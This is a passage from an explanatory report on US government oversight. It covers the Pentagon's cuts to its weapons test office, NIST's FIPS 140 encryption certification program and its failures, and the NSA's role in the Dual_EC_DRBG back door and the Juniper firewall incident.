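| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber Assessment Program | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Warren and Norcross give a higher starting figure of 126 posts. So does Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), which adds that 106 of them were filled. The 37 posts missing from the table probably belonged to two directorates that the reorganization abolished, neither of which has its own row. One handled networked, space and missile defense systems, and the other handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push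 to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The match may be inexact, because the table shows 14 posts in May 2025 for space and strategic warfare, an area that the reorganization created, and GAO may have counted some of the abolished directorates' posts there. The cut to 30 posts was 66 percent from the table's starting figure, or 76 percent from 126.

The recovery to 45 posts, which Defense News dates to September 2025, was uneven. The Cyber Assessment Program, whose red teams attack the military's own networks, got back all but one of its ten posts. Congress had specifically limited the Secretary's power to shrink that program, though the table can't show whether this is why the posts were restored. Land warfare got back one of the 15 posts it had lost.

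The office also lost rank. Its deputy directors had belonged to the Senior Executive Service, which gave them roughly the standing of two-star generals when they dealt with the military services. GAO found that this standing had helped convince the services that the office mattered in decisions about testing. After the cuts, action officers, who assess individual weapons, took on the deputies' duties in addition to their own but remained at their lower grade.

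Action officers told GAO that they had more programs to cover, programs outside their expertise, or both. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps. They also said the staff losses made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. The officers had just lost most of their colleagues and had reason to stress the damage, but the staffing figures are consistent with their account. GAO concluded that the cuts had reduced the depth and breadth of the office's oversight. It did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a defect the office would otherwise have caught, though such a case could take years to come to light.

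### Why the office oversees fewer weapons

The office's list of programs it oversees had between 237 and 266 programs from fiscal year 2021 to 2024. The number fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025.

Lost staff cannot explain the whole drop. Some programs had finished testing, some had merged, and the Pentagon had canceled others. The office removed others because it decided they no longer needed oversight. The staff shortage may have influenced those decisions, since an office with a third of its former posts has a strong reason to reduce its workload. The timing suggests that it did, because the office issued a much shorter list about two months after the memo. But nobody has published a count of how many of the 92 programs came off the list for lack of staff, and Warren and Norcross were still asking in August 2026 how the cuts had affected the list.

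Even with the shorter list of programs, each person has more to do. The office had about three programs per civilian post in May 2025, based on a count of 89 posts, and nearly four in January 2026. If it had kept all 265 programs, the January figure would have been almost six. These averages are crude, because the posts include administrative staff and a bomber takes more work to test than a radio.

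POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* counts only the programs marked for operational testing, which fell from 251 to 152, so its figures are lower than GAO's. The Army's new rifle, the XM7, is one of the weapons that lost this oversight, and it remains on the list only for live-fire testing. The weapons test office had reported that the XM7, with its electronic sight, was unlikely to get through a 72-hour wartime mission without a critical failure. The rifle fires a new kind of ammunition, and a soldier carries 140 rounds instead of 210. Live-fire tests can measure what the bullets do to a target, but not whether a squad fights better with fewer rounds and a more complicated sight. The Army can still run a trial to find out, but the office no longer has to approve the plan.

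Another gap exists because the law does not explicitly give the office oversight of programs in the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route that skips many of the usual steps. A growing number of weapons take this route. As of February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of about 110 such programs, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them. Action officers feared that the services would choose this route to avoid operational and live-fire testing, and restoring every lost post would not by itself prevent that.

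The office also lost contractors and office space. The Institute for Defense Analyses manages the Pentagon's raw test data and helps the office analyze it. The institute is a federally funded research center, a nonprofit that works mainly for a government sponsor under limits on outside business. When work under the institute's contract stopped, the office's staff lost access to the central store of test data for about two months. The lost office space included some of the secure rooms the staff needed for classified work, which made classified programs harder to oversee.

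### What Congress did

Members of both parties objected. Ken Calvert, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on defense spending, called the decision "surprising" in June 2025. At a confirmation hearing the next month, Warren asked Amy Henninger, the nominee for Director, whether she would keep adding programs to the oversight list when Congress requested it. Henninger said she would consider the requests but did not promise to grant them. The office released its shorter list a week later, before the Senate had confirmed her.

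In December 2025 Congress began requiring the Secretary of Defense to request enough money each year for the Director to carry out the office's legal duties, according to the amendment notes in CounselStack. The requirement, in Section 904 of the defense authorization act for 2026, also calls for resources for contracts with federally funded research centers, a kind of support Hegseth had cut off. But it does not set a minimum staff or budget, and the Secretary initially decides how much is enough. For fiscal year 2027, the first budget after the change, the administration proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, Responsible Statecraft reported. Warren and Norcross argue that GAO's audit shows the Pentagon is breaking the new rule. GAO was less definite. It asked Congress to consider whether the Director has enough authority over staffing to provide the oversight Congress expects.

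Congress has more direct control over spending. In early 2026, House and Senate negotiators agreed on $336 million for Pentagon test activities, including the office. That was about $18 million more than the White House had requested. An accompanying statement directed Hegseth to report within two months on the cuts and on how he planned to meet the testing requirements. Capaccio noted that such statements are not legally binding. The committees had not received the report by May 2026.

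The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) addresses the lost deputies. The version that the Armed Services Committee sent to the full House in June had a section 212 on "Deputy Directors of Operational Test and Evaluation" and a section 215 on a repository for test data. GAO had briefed the committees' staff the month before, and its report raised both subjects: whether the deputies should belong to the Senior Executive Service again, and whether the Pentagon should have its own data store instead of relying on a contractor's. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212, according to Williams (2026) in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*.

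The Senate has its own bill, S. 4784. *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the year's defense spending bill, refers to it as the authorization act. The two chambers do not appear to have published a common text. Section 212 has no legal force until they agree on one and the president signs it.

### The missing reports

On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its public website. It also put its oversight list behind a login that requires a Common Access Card, which the Pentagon issues to military personnel, government employees and some contractors. Henninger, by then the Director, personally ordered the removal of the reports, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized in Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*.

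The Pentagon said it removed the reports because adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details from them into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American defenses. Facts that are harmless separately can be revealing together, and AI makes them much easier to combine. But the reports had been public for years, so any government that wanted them could already have had copies. POGO also found on August 17 that anyone with the old addresses could still open many of the files, and it posted copies of the ones it had found. The removal did little to keep the old reports from a foreign intelligence service, though it made them harder to find for readers who didn't know where to look.

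It may also have been illegal. The office must give Congress an unclassified report with no restrictions on sharing, so the Pentagon cannot easily argue that the contents need protection. POGO points to a second law, which obliges the department to post its required reports to Congress on a public website. An earlier attempt to restrict the reports, under President Biden, ended after a public backlash.

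Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and to answer their questions by August 26. On August 31, Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that the collection was still behind the card requirement, and no outlet appears to have reported since then that it was restored. A Pentagon official would not tell Responsible Statecraft whether future annual reports would be public.

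### The powers that remained

The memo and the removal of the reports did not change the Director's legal powers over test plans, records and observers, or the Director's right to go straight to the Secretary. The rule that full-rate production must wait until the Director has reported also still stands.

The office's power to refuse a test plan survived the cuts better than most of its powers, because refusing takes only a signature. But the office needs enough staff to recognize a bad plan. Its statisticians worked out that 36 trials of the Army's bridge-laying vehicle were too few, and an action officer with more programs, some in an unfamiliar field, is less likely to notice a problem like that. The office can also still send observers to any test, but that right is less useful now that it has lost about half of its civilian posts, or nearly two-thirds if it started with 126.

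For two months the office had a legal right to the test data but couldn't access it, because the data was held by a contractor whose work had stopped. The Director can still add programs to the oversight list, but has fewer people to assign to them. The office can still report to Congress, but its reports may now be based on less thorough analysis, and the public may have to rely on members of Congress or groups like POGO to see them.

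The production rule also creates a risk for the Pentagon, because a shortage of people to review test plans and write the reports could delay some of the weapons Hegseth wanted to speed up.

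## How does the government certify encryption products?

Hegseth could shrink the weapons test office with a memo because its staff worked for him. The people who test encryption for the civilian side of the US government work for private laboratories, which are paid by the companies whose products they test. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes the standard, and NIST and a Canadian agency decide which products meet it. Their module validation program has certified more than 5,000 modules, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016).

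### What the program certifies

A cryptographic module is the part of a product that handles encryption. It generates and stores keys, encrypts and decrypts data, and signs messages so that recipients can check who sent them. A module can be a software library, a chip or a sealed box. The developer defines the module's boundary, and the certification program examines only what is inside it. One product can contain several modules. Apple, for example, has submitted separate modules for the core of its operating system, for ordinary apps and for the hardware that stores keys.

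A federal agency that needs to encrypt unclassified data must use a certified module. NIST treats data encrypted any other way as "unprotected plaintext", as if it had never been encrypted.

The standard is Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140. Its first version dates from 1994, and the program has certified modules to the third version, FIPS 140-3, since September 2020. The standard has four security levels, which differ most visibly in physical protection.

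| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Approved algorithms that work correctly, and self-tests. Software running on an ordinary computer can qualify. |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering, and checks on an operator's role, such as administrator |
| 3 | A stronger enclosure that erases the keys if someone opens it, and checks on each operator's identity |
| 4 | Detection of intrusion from any direction, and protection against extreme temperatures and voltages |

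Level 4 suits equipment in places with no guards. According to SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained*, Level 3 is the usual requirement for the keys of certificate authorities, the organizations that vouch for the identity of websites. A higher level means better protection against someone who gets hold of the device, but it does not mean the encryption itself is stronger.

### From laboratory to certificate

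The module for Go, a programming language from Google, is a software library that performs encryption for Go programs. It went through the process in about a year. The company Geomys managed the certification and reported on it in a newsletter.

The developer first hires an accredited laboratory. The laboratory runs each algorithm on inputs with known answers and checks the outputs. It also studies the module's source of random numbers, since an attacker who can predict those numbers can guess the keys. Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 November update* (2025) mentions that the laboratory asked for 300 million more random samples than the company had sent. The laboratory then reviews the source code and tests the module's functions against a detailed list of requirements. By February 2026 the Go module had its algorithm certificate and had finished laboratory testing, according to Geomys' *Go and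 FIPS 140 February update* (2026).

Next, the laboratory sends the government its report and a signed letter recommending certification. NIST's *Modules In Process* lists the remaining steps. NIST collects a fee, makes a quick first check and assigns reviewers when they are available. The reviewers send comments to the laboratory, which may have to run more tests or rewrite documents. Once all issues are resolved, the program assigns a certificate number and posts the result.

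The Go module received certificate 5581 at Level 1 in November 2026. The certificate is valid for five years and includes a caveat that it gives no assurance about the strength of keys loaded from outside the module.

In *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, his slides from an October 2025 conference, Jason Lawlor of the testing company Lightship Security warned developers that a module must conform completely and that "close enough" would fail. *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, by the industry analyst ABI Research, puts the cost to a developer at $200,000 or more, including fees and consultants.

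### A tester paid by the developer

Each of the five roles belongs to a different party here, except that NIST both sets the standard and certifies the products. The laboratory tests the products, and federal agencies use them. NIST encrypts its own data, like any agency, but has no mission that depends on a particular product passing.

Its Canadian partner, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, is less separate. The Centre is a branch of the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency and the counterpart of the NSA, so the same organization certifies encryption products and breaks encryption.

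The laboratory has a reason to please the developer, who can take the next product to a competitor, but none to please the government user. It collects the fee and bears almost none of the loss if an agency's data leaks. It does risk losing its accreditation, without which it can no longer do this work. The accrediting body, the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program, is also part of NIST.

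The other safeguard is that NIST and its partner review every laboratory's report, so a laboratory can recommend a certificate but cannot issue one. The reviewers mostly read documents and do not repeat the tests. David Hawes, who manages the program at NIST, said reviews meant going through hundreds of pages and had typically been done by junior staff, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). Reviewers might not notice if a laboratory left out an unfavorable result.

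If someone reports a flaw in a certified module, NIST removes sensitive details and forwards the report to the laboratory that tested the module. That laboratory is the first to judge whether it missed something. If the flaw looks real, NIST and the laboratory confirm it together, then NIST and the accreditor investigate the laboratory's methods. They can require corrections, and the module can lose its certificate.

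### Certified products that failed

In January 2010 the German security company SySS showed that it could open encrypted USB drives from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim without the password. The drives used sound encryption and had Level 2 certificates. But software on the user's computer checked the password, and if it was correct, the software always sent the drive the same unlocking code. SySS wrote a program that sent the code directly. Kingston recalled its drives. In its first analysis, NIST placed the fault in the software that authorized decryption, which was outside the certified module.

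The drives were badly designed, but the laboratories could pass them because the standard let developers leave the password check outside the boundary of the tested module. NIST still warns that a certificate gives no assurance that a product uses its module correctly.

The flaw that Czech, Slovak and other researchers found in Infineon chips in 2017 was inside the boundary. An RSA key, used for signatures and for exchanging other keys, depends on two large secret prime numbers. Infineon's software saved time by choosing only primes of the form

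*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*),

where *M* is the product of the first several dozen or more primes, and *k* and *a* are random. This left far fewer possible primes than an attacker should have to search. The pattern also carried over to the public half of the key, so anyone could tell within moments whether a key was vulnerable. The researchers estimated that breaking a common 2,048-bit key would take at most about 100 years on one processor core, which an attacker could divide among thousands of rented machines. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards.

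The flaw was in Infineon's design, and the tests did not detect it. The numbers were prime and the keys worked, so the module would pass a test of whether it produced working keys. A statistical check on a batch of keys would have exposed the pattern, which is roughly how the researchers found it.

In 2019 the security-key maker Yubico replaced its YubiKey FIPS series, a version of its login device sold mainly to governments and their contractors. FIPS 140 requires a module to test itself each time it powers up. In these devices, the self-tests left predictable data in the store of random numbers, and the first operations afterward used it. Up to 80 bits of a random value could be predictable, which mattered little for a 2,048-bit RSA key but could expose the key used to make some shorter signatures. The ordinary YubiKey did not run the self-tests and did not have the flaw. 808bits' *FIPS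 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) points out that the certified model was therefore the weaker one. Yubico was responsible for the bug, although it arose in self-tests that the standard required. The laboratory's tests should still have caught that the random number generator's output was partly predictable after startup.

The standard is more to blame for EUCLEAK, a flaw that the French company NinjaLab published in 2024. An attacker with physical access to an Infineon chip could work out the secret key by measuring the chip's radio emissions while it signed a message. FIPS 140-2 did not require tests for such leaks unless the developer claimed to prevent them. 808bits also lists Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the NSA promoted. Its weakness was in the published standard itself.

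Official tests can have bugs too. While preparing the Go module, its developers checked the sample inputs that NIST supplies for ML-DSA, a new signature algorithm. The algorithm has to discard some candidate signatures and try again. Geomys reported that most of the samples meant to test this step did not test it.

None of these cases provides evidence that a laboratory was lenient with a paying client. A laboratory paid by the government and running the same tests would probably have passed the same products. But favoritism remains possible, because outsiders found most of the flaws by examining products and could not see what happened in the laboratories.

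### Waiting for the certifier

The certifier has caused longer delays than the laboratories. In October 2025 Lawlor put the wait in the government's queue at 13 to 15 months, compared with two to four months for testing. He estimated that the whole program had about 15 people serving 23 laboratories, with 236 modules in process.

The queue has since become much shorter. Hawes said in January 2026 that the backlog was about six months, down from nearly two years in 2020, although the 30 most recent certifications had taken an average of 348 days. On November 30, 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* contained 181 modules. Only 13 of those shown publicly were waiting for a reviewer. Nine had waited less than five weeks, and the other four, all from the chipmaker SK hynix, had waited since 2025. About 70 modules were under review and about 50 were back with the laboratories, so review and answering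 comments now take up much of the remaining time.

Two modules tracked by the research project sec-certs show the change. An Amazon module that joined the list in May 2025 took at least 377 days, about 330 of them spent waiting for review, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. A Google module that joined in January 2026 took at least 192 days.

The program worked through the backlog while losing staff. NIST has lost more than 700 jobs since the start of 2025. The laboratory that includes the program lost about 89, including the head of the testing and validation group, leaving 289. Hawes said the progress came "in spite of the loss" and that the queue would be shorter if the staff had stayed. The cuts affected the certifier but not the testers who report to it, because they are privately employed.

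Some of the speed came from checking less. In February 2024, when the program had certified only 19 modules under FIPS 140-3, it announced a temporary certificate for modules already in the queue. *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*, by the accredited laboratory atsec, describes these certificates as valid for two years instead of five, with "reduced assurance" because the review is less rigorous. The program had issued more than 147 by the time of a 2025 conference. It returned to normal certificates that year but then planned narrower reviews for some modules, such as Level 1 software. The public figures cover how long reviews take but not how many faults the lighter ones miss.

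NIST hopes to cut the wait to days through automation. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2025) describes the current process as heavily manual and unable to keep pace with technology. Celi and Calis's group includes people from Cisco, Amazon and atsec, so developers and a laboratory have helped design the replacement. At an October 2026 meeting, program staff, laboratories and developers were also due to discuss using language models in reviews, according to *Join wolfSSL at FIPS ‘n’ Chips 2026, October 26-27 in Austin, Texas!* (Ishikiriyama, 2026).

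Automation could also shift testing to the developers themselves. In a March status report, NIST (2026) described its goal as a set of tools that organizations could use to test their own products and send the results directly to NIST. That may work for algorithms, where NIST can choose the inputs and compare the answers with its own. It is less clear how self-testing would catch a fault like the one in the USB drives, which someone had to go looking for.

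### Retired certificates and unpatched software

On September 21, 2026, the program moved every remaining certificate under the older FIPS 140-2 to its "historical" list. According to *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026), agencies should not include the modules these certificates cover in new purchases, but the equipment they already have keeps working. A historical certificate differs from a revoked one, which an agency can no longer cite as evidence of compliance. The change did not make the products less secure, and the program had not found new faults in them.

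The retirement left buyers with fewer choices. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, counted 854 module records under FIPS 140-3 in December. Only 23 covered either of two main algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Agencies that need certified modules may have to wait for this kind of encryption, which browsers already use.

A certificate covers an exact version of a module, so when the developer repairs a security flaw, the repaired version is not automatically certified. An agency may then have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired version that NIST treats as no encryption. The rule deters developers from adding untested changes, but it also penalizes them for fixing flaws.

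The program has a shorter route for updates, which can be quick. Yubico had a certified replacement for its faulty firmware by the end of April 2019, before it announced the flaw in June. New features take longer. OpenSSL, a free encryption library that many products use, added the quantum-resistant algorithms in April 2025 and got its certificate about 19 months later.

Even then, Hurst notes, a customer may have to wait for each product's maker to adopt the certified version. Some makers build a copy of OpenSSL into their own program, and updating the computer's main copy doesn't change it. The problem can spread to other certifications. *SoK* (2026), a review of failures in a separate scheme for evaluating whole products, describes a certificate that predates the patch in the shipped software as a "hard stop".

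Some buyers avoid the problem by ignoring the rules. A sales engineer told 808bits that more than 90 percent of customers who buy certified hardware for storing keys turn off its certified mode. That is one person's estimate, and it covers private companies that may not be required to use that mode.

### Encryption for classified systems

NIST's program does not cover classified systems, which Congress left outside NIST's authority in 1987. For those systems, the NSA sets the requirements, approves the equipment, and also uses it to protect its own secrets.

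Contractors usually build the traditional products, called Type 1. The NSA specifies or approves the algorithms, evaluates the design, certifies the result and supplies keys. A newer route, Commercial Solutions for Classified, lets agencies protect classified data with two independent layers of commercial encryption, so that a flaw in one layer does not expose the data. Private laboratories evaluate many of the commercial products under an NSA-run program. *SoK* notes that the program requires certificates from NIST's algorithm tests wherever NIST offers them, so the NSA relies partly on the civilian system.

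Combining the roles is less dangerous here than in weapons buying because the NSA has good reason to be strict. It would lose its own secrets if a Type 1 device failed. Its codebreakers also know which attacks work, and a separate certifier would have to learn some of that from the NSA.

Outsiders have almost no way to judge whether the NSA does the job well. The agency does not publish its test reports on Type 1 equipment or the share of designs it rejects. SySS could buy the USB drives in a shop, and academics could collect keys from Infineon chips, but researchers cannot legally buy a Type 1 device and take it apart. The lack of known design failures is therefore weak evidence that there have been none.

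In the best-known breach, John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold key lists to the Soviet Union from the late 1960s. North Korea captured American cipher machines aboard the USS *Pueblo* in 1968. With the keys and the machines, the Soviets could read naval messages without finding any flaw in the machines' design. The FBI did not arrest Walker until 1985.

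## Did the NSA keep influence over civilian encryption standards?

In 1987 Congress gave NIST, a civilian agency, the job of writing encryption standards for the government's unclassified systems, but the NSA kept considerable influence over them. In 2006 NIST standardized a random-number generator that the NSA had designed, and the NSA very probably had a secret way to predict its output. The private laboratories that tested products using the generator had no stake in weak encryption, but they tested against a standard that the NSA had helped write. The NSA stood to gain from weak encryption because it gathers intelligence by reading other people's messages.

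### The fight over who sets the standard

In September 1984 President Reagan signed the *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, a directive that put the NSA's director in charge of securing government computers and communications. The director could "review and approve all standards" in the field, including those for unclassified information whose loss might harm national security. The National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, could issue only the computer security standards that a committee under the president's national security adviser approved. An NSA official later wrote in a memo that his agency had "engineered" the directive. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, obtained the memo and quotes it in its *Computer Security Act of 1987*.

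Congress thought a military intelligence agency should not control unclassified information. The Computer Security Act of 1987 made NIST responsible for standards that protect sensitive unclassified data in federal computers, and required it to draw on the NSA's technical advice where appropriate. The president could reject or change a standard, but could not delegate that power and had to notify two congressional committees.

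In March 1989 the heads of NIST and the NSA signed an agreement on how to carry out the law. The agreement, reprinted in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (Schneier, 1996), set up a working group with three members from each agency. The group would review any new security technique for civilian systems before it became public, to check that it was consistent with national security. If the agencies could not agree within 60 days, either could appeal to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and the dispute could then go to the president. NIST could not act on the matter until the dispute was settled. NIST also promised to ask for the NSA's help on "all matters" involving cryptographic algorithms.

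In May 1989, GAO told a House subcommittee that the agreement gave the NSA more than the advisory role Congress had intended. Socolar (1989), in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, said the NSA could get the president to stop a standard before NIST issued it, without the notice to Congress that the law required. NIST answered that the clause covered only proposed research projects and gave the group no authority over standards. Socolar replied that the NSA could still delay research that NIST considered worthwhile. He conceded that NIST might keep firm control in practice, whatever the agreement said.

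Industry wanted NIST's next big standard to be based on RSA, which can both sign messages and help encrypt them, but NIST chose an NSA design that could only sign. Banisar (1993), writing for a group that opposed the NSA's role, publicized documents suggesting that the NSA had dominated the working group and insisted on secrecy. The NSA had heavily censored the documents, so the record is incomplete. Companies mostly ignored the standard and used RSA anyway.

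NIST and the NSA replaced their 1989 agreement in 2010. The new version dropped the 60-day appeal and the rule that NIST must wait, but kept the review before publication. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, compared the two texts for *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a review by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. He thought that if the 1989 version was read as giving the NSA a veto, the veto might have been illegal. By 2010, though, the NSA's random-number generator had been in a NIST standard for four years.

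### How Dual_EC_DRBG works

To make keys, computers collect a small amount of real randomness, such as electrical noise, and use a generator to stretch it into a long stream of random-looking numbers. The generator keeps a secret number, its internal state, which it updates after each output. Anyone who learns the state can calculate all later output, including keys.

Dual_EC_DRBG, one of four generators in NIST's 2006 standard, uses an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding any two to get a third. Multiplying a point by a number *n* means adding it to itself *n* times. A computer can do that quickly even when *n* is enormous, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to work out *n* from only the starting point and the result.

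The standard supplied two fixed points on the curve, *P* and *Q*. If x(*A*) is the horizontal coordinate of a point *A*, and *s* is the current state, each round has three steps:

1. Compute *r* = x(*sP*).
2. Compute x(*rQ*), delete its first 16 bits, and output the rest.
3. Compute x(*rP*), which becomes the new state.

The output depends on *Q* and the new state depends on *P*, so the design is safe only if nobody knows how the two points are related. In August 2007, the Microsoft researchers Shumow and Ferguson noted in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual* that some number *e* must exist for which *P* = *eQ*. Whoever created the points could have picked *e* first and used it to calculate one point from the other. Anyone else would have to work out *e* from the points, which nobody knows how to do.

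An attacker who has *e* and sees an output can recover the point *rQ* and multiply it by *e*:

*e*(*rQ*) = *r*(*eQ*) = *rP*.

The horizontal coordinate of *rP* is the generator's next state. The 16 deleted bits barely slow the attacker down, because they leave only 65,536 possibilities to try. For each one, the attacker calculates what the generator would produce next and compares it with the actual output. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a site by researchers who studied the generator, 32 bytes of output are enough for this attack. Many devices send that much random data unencrypted when setting up a secure connection.

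The same trick works in ordinary arithmetic. Suppose the "points" are whole numbers, and each multiplication keeps only the remainder after dividing by 101. If *Q* = 7 and *e* = 5, then *P* = 35. If the state is 3, then *r* is 3 × 35 = 105, which leaves 4. The output is 4 × 7 = 28, and the new state is 4 × 35 = 140, which leaves 39. An eavesdropper who knows *e* and has seen only the output 28 can multiply it by 5, which also gives 140 and leaves 39, and then calculate that the next output will be 61. Anyone can find *e* in this example by dividing 35 by 7, but the equivalent division on the real curve is hard.

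### What the NSA did and what people infer

Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse anyone of planting a back door, and said they did not know whether the designer had been aware of the problem. The banking-industry committee that first standardized the generator already knew by 2005 that someone could choose the points this way. In January of that year, the encryption company Certicom filed for a patent that described the trick and a way to prevent it.

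NIST missed several chances to act. According to Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer who took part in the 2014 review, NIST staff asked the company Cygnacom in October 2004 where the points came from and were told that the NSA had said not to talk about it. In 2006 researchers found that the generator's output was slightly biased, so not quite random. Throwing away more bits of each output would have fixed the bias. It would also have made the back door impractical to use, though nobody realized that until later. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST, which had no elliptic-curve expert, accepted that. NIST kept the generator because the Defense Department was already using it and a back door seemed unlikely.

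Dual_EC_DRBG was about a thousand times slower than the alternatives, according to Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013). Schneier (2007), in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, advised readers not to use it "under any circumstances". NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number and no plans to withdraw the generator.

In September 2013, news organizations published documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked. One described an NSA program to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence the standards for them. The New York Times reported that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness Shumow and Ferguson found. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default generator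 in a widely used software library. RSA denied entering any contract with the intention of weakening its products.

It is well documented that the NSA designed the generator, supplied the points, resisted a change that would have closed the back door, and had a program for weakening commercial encryption. Nobody outside the agency has shown that it knows *e*, so that remains an inference, and the outside reviewers differed on how strong it is. Felten thought a back door "highly likely", and Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA, considered it almost certain. Steven Lipner of Microsoft saw "no clear signs" that either agency had deliberately undermined the generator.

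The NSA told NIST that it had generated the points in a secure, classified way. That may be true, and an agency that classifies most of its work might have classified the method out of habit. But there were already ways to choose points so that anyone could check that they weren't rigged. The NSA could easily have cleared itself by using one and never did, which is a good reason to side with Felten and Rivest.

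### How certification made things worse

NIST's certification program gave the NSA an argument for keeping the generator in the standard. According to Lipner, the NSA wanted to keep it so that existing devices that used it could be certified. NIST could have refused, but Lipner found no sign that it questioned whether this reason was good enough.

The program then discouraged developers from protecting themselves. The standard let them generate their own points, but a product had to include the NSA's points to be certified. Preneel noted that adding a second set would probably have delayed certification, and NIST knew of nobody who had asked to have one validated. More than 50 certified modules included Dual_EC, although many probably never used it, since most also offered other generators.

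The laboratory tests could not have revealed the back door, because they check a generator's outputs against the standard, and the back door was in the points the standard specified. A developer who removed the weakness by changing the formula would have failed the tests. Stricter or more independent laboratories would have enforced the flawed design more reliably.

The tests also missed an ordinary bug. OpenSSL had included Dual_EC in a certified module because a paying sponsor asked for it. In December 2013 the project announced that this version of the generator failed whenever a program tried to use it normally, even though it had passed the laboratory's tests. Nobody had complained, so evidently nobody was using it. The fix was tiny, but it would have meant certifying the module again, so the developers decided to remove the generator instead.

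### Juniper

In December 2015, the network equipment maker Juniper Networks announced it had found unauthorized code in ScreenOS, the software that runs its NetScreen firewalls. Companies and governments used these firewalls to connect their offices over encrypted links. Researchers who compared versions of the software found that someone had replaced Juniper's *Q* with a different one. Whoever chose the new *Q* needed only to record the traffic to decrypt it.

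Juniper had taken two precautions with Dual_EC. It used its own *Q* instead of the NSA's, and it passed the output through a second generator, which should have hidden the numbers an attacker needed. But CIO reported that an independent researcher, Willem Pinckaers, found an error in the code connecting the two generators. The error made the software skip the second generator and release Dual_EC's raw output. The intruder therefore only had to replace a few constants in a back door that was already there. The altered software had been in use since 2012.

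Reuters reported in 2020 that Juniper had told members of Congress an unnamed national government was behind the change. The NSA had told a senator's staff that it had written a "lessons learned" report about the affair, but later said it could not find the report.

The incident is relevant to the common argument that a back door does no harm if only the NSA can use it. Rivest believed this was true of Dual_EC's back door, since a rival spy agency would need the secret number. Felten argued that all the suspected back doors in NIST standards also made users less safe from other attackers. Juniper's customers were not using the NSA's points, so their case doesn't show whether the NSA knew *e*. It does support Felten's argument, because an attacker who could alter the software needed only a new *Q*, and an altered constant is hard to notice when nobody can explain the original.

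### Why NIST still wanted the NSA's help

The NSA's advice has also made civilian encryption stronger. In the 1970s the National Bureau of Standards worked with the NSA on the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher based on an IBM design. The version published in 1977 had new S-boxes, the tables a cipher uses to scramble data. Nobody explained the changes, and many cryptographers suspected a back door.

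They learned the likely reason around 1990, when Israeli researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for patterns in how the results differ, which can reveal the key. DES resisted the attack unusually well. Lipner noted that IBM's earlier cipher, despite its much longer key, would have been weaker than DES against an attacker who knew the technique.

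Felten credits the NSA with the better S-boxes. But Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, wrote in 1994 that his team had known about the attack by 1974, designed the S-boxes to resist it, and kept quiet after talking to the NSA. It is uncertain how much credit the agency deserves, but it knew about the attack when the public did not, and the final standard resisted it.

The NSA also pushed for a shorter key. IBM had proposed 64 bits and the standard had 56, which left an attacker 256 times fewer keys to try. Felten knew of no technical justification, although Lipner pointed out that a short key made the cipher easier to build into the chips of the time. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days. DES resisted more sophisticated attacks, but its weakness against this expensive one suited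 the NSA, which could have afforded such a machine much earlier.

A clearer example came in the 1990s, when the NSA made a small change to its own hash function, a tool for detecting whether someone has altered a file. It did not explain the change, but researchers later found attacks that worked much better on the original version. NIST had no comparable source for this kind of advice. In 2014 Rivest described NIST's staff as "just a handful of cryptographers" and the NSA's as the largest collection in the world.

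### NIST's reforms

Within days of the Snowden reports, NIST recommended against using Dual_EC. It dropped the generator from a draft of the standard in April 2014 and from the final text in 2015. It also asked its Visiting Committee to examine how the mistake had happened, and the committee brought in seven outside experts, including Felten, Lipner, Preneel and Rivest.

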